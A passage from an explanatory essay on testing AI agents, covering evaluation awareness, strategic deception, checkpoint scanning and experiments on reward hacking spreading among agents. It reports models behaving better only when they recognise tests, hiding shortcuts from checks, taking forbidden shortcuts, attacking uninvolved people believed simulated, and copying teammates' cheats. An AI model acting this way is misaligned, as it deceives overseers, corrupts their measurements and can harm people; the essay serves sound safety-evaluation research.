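Hollander criticizes replays for staying close to incidents that have already happened. He would vary where the conflicting instruction comes from, what kind of conflict it is, whether the action is reversible, and how far into a long job the conflict arises. Three sources, four kinds of conflict, two levels of reversibility and three stages of the job give 72 combinations, and replaying a single incident covers only one of them, however many times it is repeated. It makes sense to include the stage of the job because OpenAI found that its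 models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

### Failures at a rate and failures on purpose

Hollander says coverage is much better suited to safety than to security, because failure rates mean little once an adversary can find the worst case and choose it. Suppose a car handles 9,999 of 10,000 equally common situations correctly and always crashes in the last one. In ordinary driving, it will crash in about one situation out of 10,000, and engineers can decide whether that rate is acceptable. But a saboteur who knows about the last situation can make the car crash every time.

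He sees both problems in AI. Training a mostly well-behaved model to behave well in unusual cases is like a safety problem. Defending against a model that already has harmful goals is more like a security problem, because the model itself may look for gaps in the tests.

*When is misalignment just a bug* describes several kinds of failure between these extremes, again using its hypothetical medical AI. The AI might mark borderline symptoms as "resolved" because this earns a reward and nobody said it was wrong. It might prescribe an overpriced treatment and sincerely believe its medical justification, or knowingly break a rule without hiding it. It might also hide its shortcuts only where it expects somebody to check, so random tests in unexpected places can still catch it. The worst case is strategic deception, in which the AI pursues a hidden goal across many tasks, recognises when people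 are testing it, and manipulates the evidence they see. Hollander thinks most failures seen today are of the earlier kinds, which testing can find, but that strategic deception may account for most of the risk.

This possibility makes it harder to interpret a falling number of bugs, which could reflect acceptable risk, stalled testing or a system that is adapting to the tests. For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of cases, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90 per cent of tests. The measured rate is then

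0.05 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.005

or 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the rate when the model does not think it is in a test. If three successive versions recognise none, half and 90 per cent of the tests, the measured rate falls from 5 to 2.5 to 0.5 per cent. This looks like steady improvement, although the model's behaviour outside tests has not changed at all.

More tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.5 per cent more precisely. If developers knew that the model recognised 90 per cent of the tests, they could correct the result by multiplying it by ten. If the model recognised 95 per cent, they would have to multiply by 20, so an error of five percentage points in the recognition rate can change the estimated risk by a factor of two.

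### What the figures on evaluation awareness measure

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that people are testing it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A model can consider this possibility without being convinced of it, and even being convinced would not necessarily change what it does.

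In its own audits, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test, and that this had influenced a specific choice, in 43 per cent of transcripts. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator examines the model's internal activity during each audit and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10, with scores of 6 or more counting towards these figures. As cheema points out, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether the influence made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

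A model can recognise that it is being tested far more often than it says so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72 per cent of the time and mentioned this in 11 per cent of interactions. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no ability to recognise tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

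Developers cannot tell from these percentages alone how far test results differ from real use. They also need to know how often the model mistakes real work for a test. If the model in the example suspects a test in 90 per cent of its real jobs too, it misbehaves in 0.5 per cent of them, and the measured rate is correct. If it suspects a test in only 10 per cent of real jobs, it misbehaves in 4.5 per cent of them.

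The example also assumes that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model's reasoning about being evaluated reduced its covert actions. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found that recognising that a situation was artificial did not reliably improve Gemini's behaviour. Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted the situation as a puzzle or a test of ability.

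In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report a similar result from OpenAI. They compared safety tests with real use in cases where an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and all six models did worse in the tests. A test can therefore overstate risk as well as understate it. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its behaviour substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved performance in opposite directions.

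A small experiment on Claude fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. From that line, the model could learn both that it was being tested and what the test measured, and the experiment cannot show which mattered. It used a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

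XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI, which both have close access to the models, found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. It also reports that they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the tests.

A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. During a security evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack uninvolved people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Järviniemi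 and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it believes it is in a simulation.

### Whether "test or not" is the only dimension that matters

A reader on LessWrong doubted that coverage helps against a deceptive model. The reader argued that, above some level of capability, the only dimension that matters is whether the model is in a test, and developers cannot vary this inside a test. They could test every combination of temptation and role and find good behaviour in every bucket, because every run would still be a test.

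Hollander agreed that testing a model's behaviour is not enough against a fully formed adversary, but gave reasons to think coverage can still help. The first is that deception may take time to develop. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. They could test each checkpoint on pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether they contain signs of a test or of oversight. Suppose a checkpoint misbehaves in 10 of 200 runs without the signs and in none of 200 with them. If the signs made no difference, the chance of all 10 cases of misbehaviour falling in the runs without them would be less than one in a thousand. A gap that first appears at one checkpoint and then grows would suggest when the model began to adapt to the tests.

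Hollander concedes that this works only if deception develops gradually during training. A model might instead work out during a single task that deceiving people would help it, in which case no earlier checkpoint would contain partly developed deception. The method also fails if early checkpoints can already recognise the paired scenarios.

His second reply is that tests differ from real use in many details, such as file names, timing or an implausibly easy chance to misbehave. Developers can vary these details, measure how well the model tells tests from real work, and make the tests more realistic until it does little better than guessing. This would make it harder for the model to behave well only during tests. But some real situations are hard to imitate, especially those that would give a model a great deal of power. Even if the model recognised few tests overall, it could still recognise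 those where the stakes are highest.

Two other proposals would limit what the model can find out. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) suggests removing details of specific tests and oversight methods from the training data of potentially dangerous models. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) proposes making real use look more like a test, so that a deceptive model could never be sure it would get away with misbehaving. The AISI incident shows a danger in the second proposal, because a model that thinks real people are simulated may take less care not to harm them.

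Hollander also points out that developers can test the defences around a model without convincing it that the situation is real. For example, they can play recorded violations to a second model that acts as a guard and count how many it stops. Foretellix recommends testing the main model alone, the guard alone, and then both together. Otherwise, a good guard could hide a decline in the main model.

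Hollander is considering an experiment that could help settle the disagreement. Researchers would deliberately leave a gap in a training environment's oversight, so that they know what counts as exploiting it. They would then block the easy forms of cheating, which may push the model towards cheating only when it sees no oversight. After repeating this with different gaps, they could check whether the paired scenarios reveal the change before concealment is complete. The case for scanning checkpoints would be much stronger if the warning usually comes early, but the objection would be largely right if models go from open cheating to complete concealment between two checkpoints. Hollander acknowledges that the training might only teach a model to recognise the artificial signs of oversight, so researchers would also need to test it with signs it has never seen.

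Comparisons with real use would provide better evidence. Before releasing a model to a small group, developers could predict how often it will misbehave in each bucket, then compare the predictions with monitored use. If the predictions held across several generations of models, including in buckets with strong temptations, this would be good evidence that the tests measure real behaviour. It would be weaker evidence about a model that detects the monitoring and would misbehave only without it.

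### Cheating that spreads between agents

The build-and-verify proposal also assumes that the designing and checking agents don't collude. An experiment from November 2026 suggests that agents can pick up bad behaviour just by seeing each other's work.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

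OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7 per cent of cases when it worked alone. In teams, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Agents given that sentence while working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68.

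The agents could also read a shared record of submitted code, with each submission labelled as successful or not. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had later reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats in the record still cheated.

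Vaid then built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 per cent within three rounds. Over the experiment, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for the others.

The evidence is mixed on whether the habit carries over to new work. In one experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

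Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially when the record had not labelled the cheat as accepted. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings. When the record did label the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning.

The agents had no secret agreement and the record was open to all of them, so this is not collusion in the usual sense. One of Hollander's remedies for collusion is to paraphrase documents before a checker reads them, but a paraphrase would still show that a cheat had passed. Using a different model might help. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5,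 so a company would have to test the models it plans to use.

It would also have to test them together, with different kinds of work in the shared record. Testing Luna alone would have shown a failure rate of 7 per cent and missed the 94 per cent. After the discovery of the hidden message board at OpenAI, Foretellix suggested adding the ways agents can communicate to the coverage map. The map should also include what agents can see of each other's accepted work.

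Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to agents designing a car. Cheats could still spread among such agents, because they would share a record of which designs had passed. If a braking design passes only because a simulator models wet roads as dry, other agents may copy whatever made it pass. Foretellix recommends rewarding agents for reporting faulty tests and giving them a way to contact a person at any time. That would give agents a better option than cheating or failing, but it would reveal only the faults they report.
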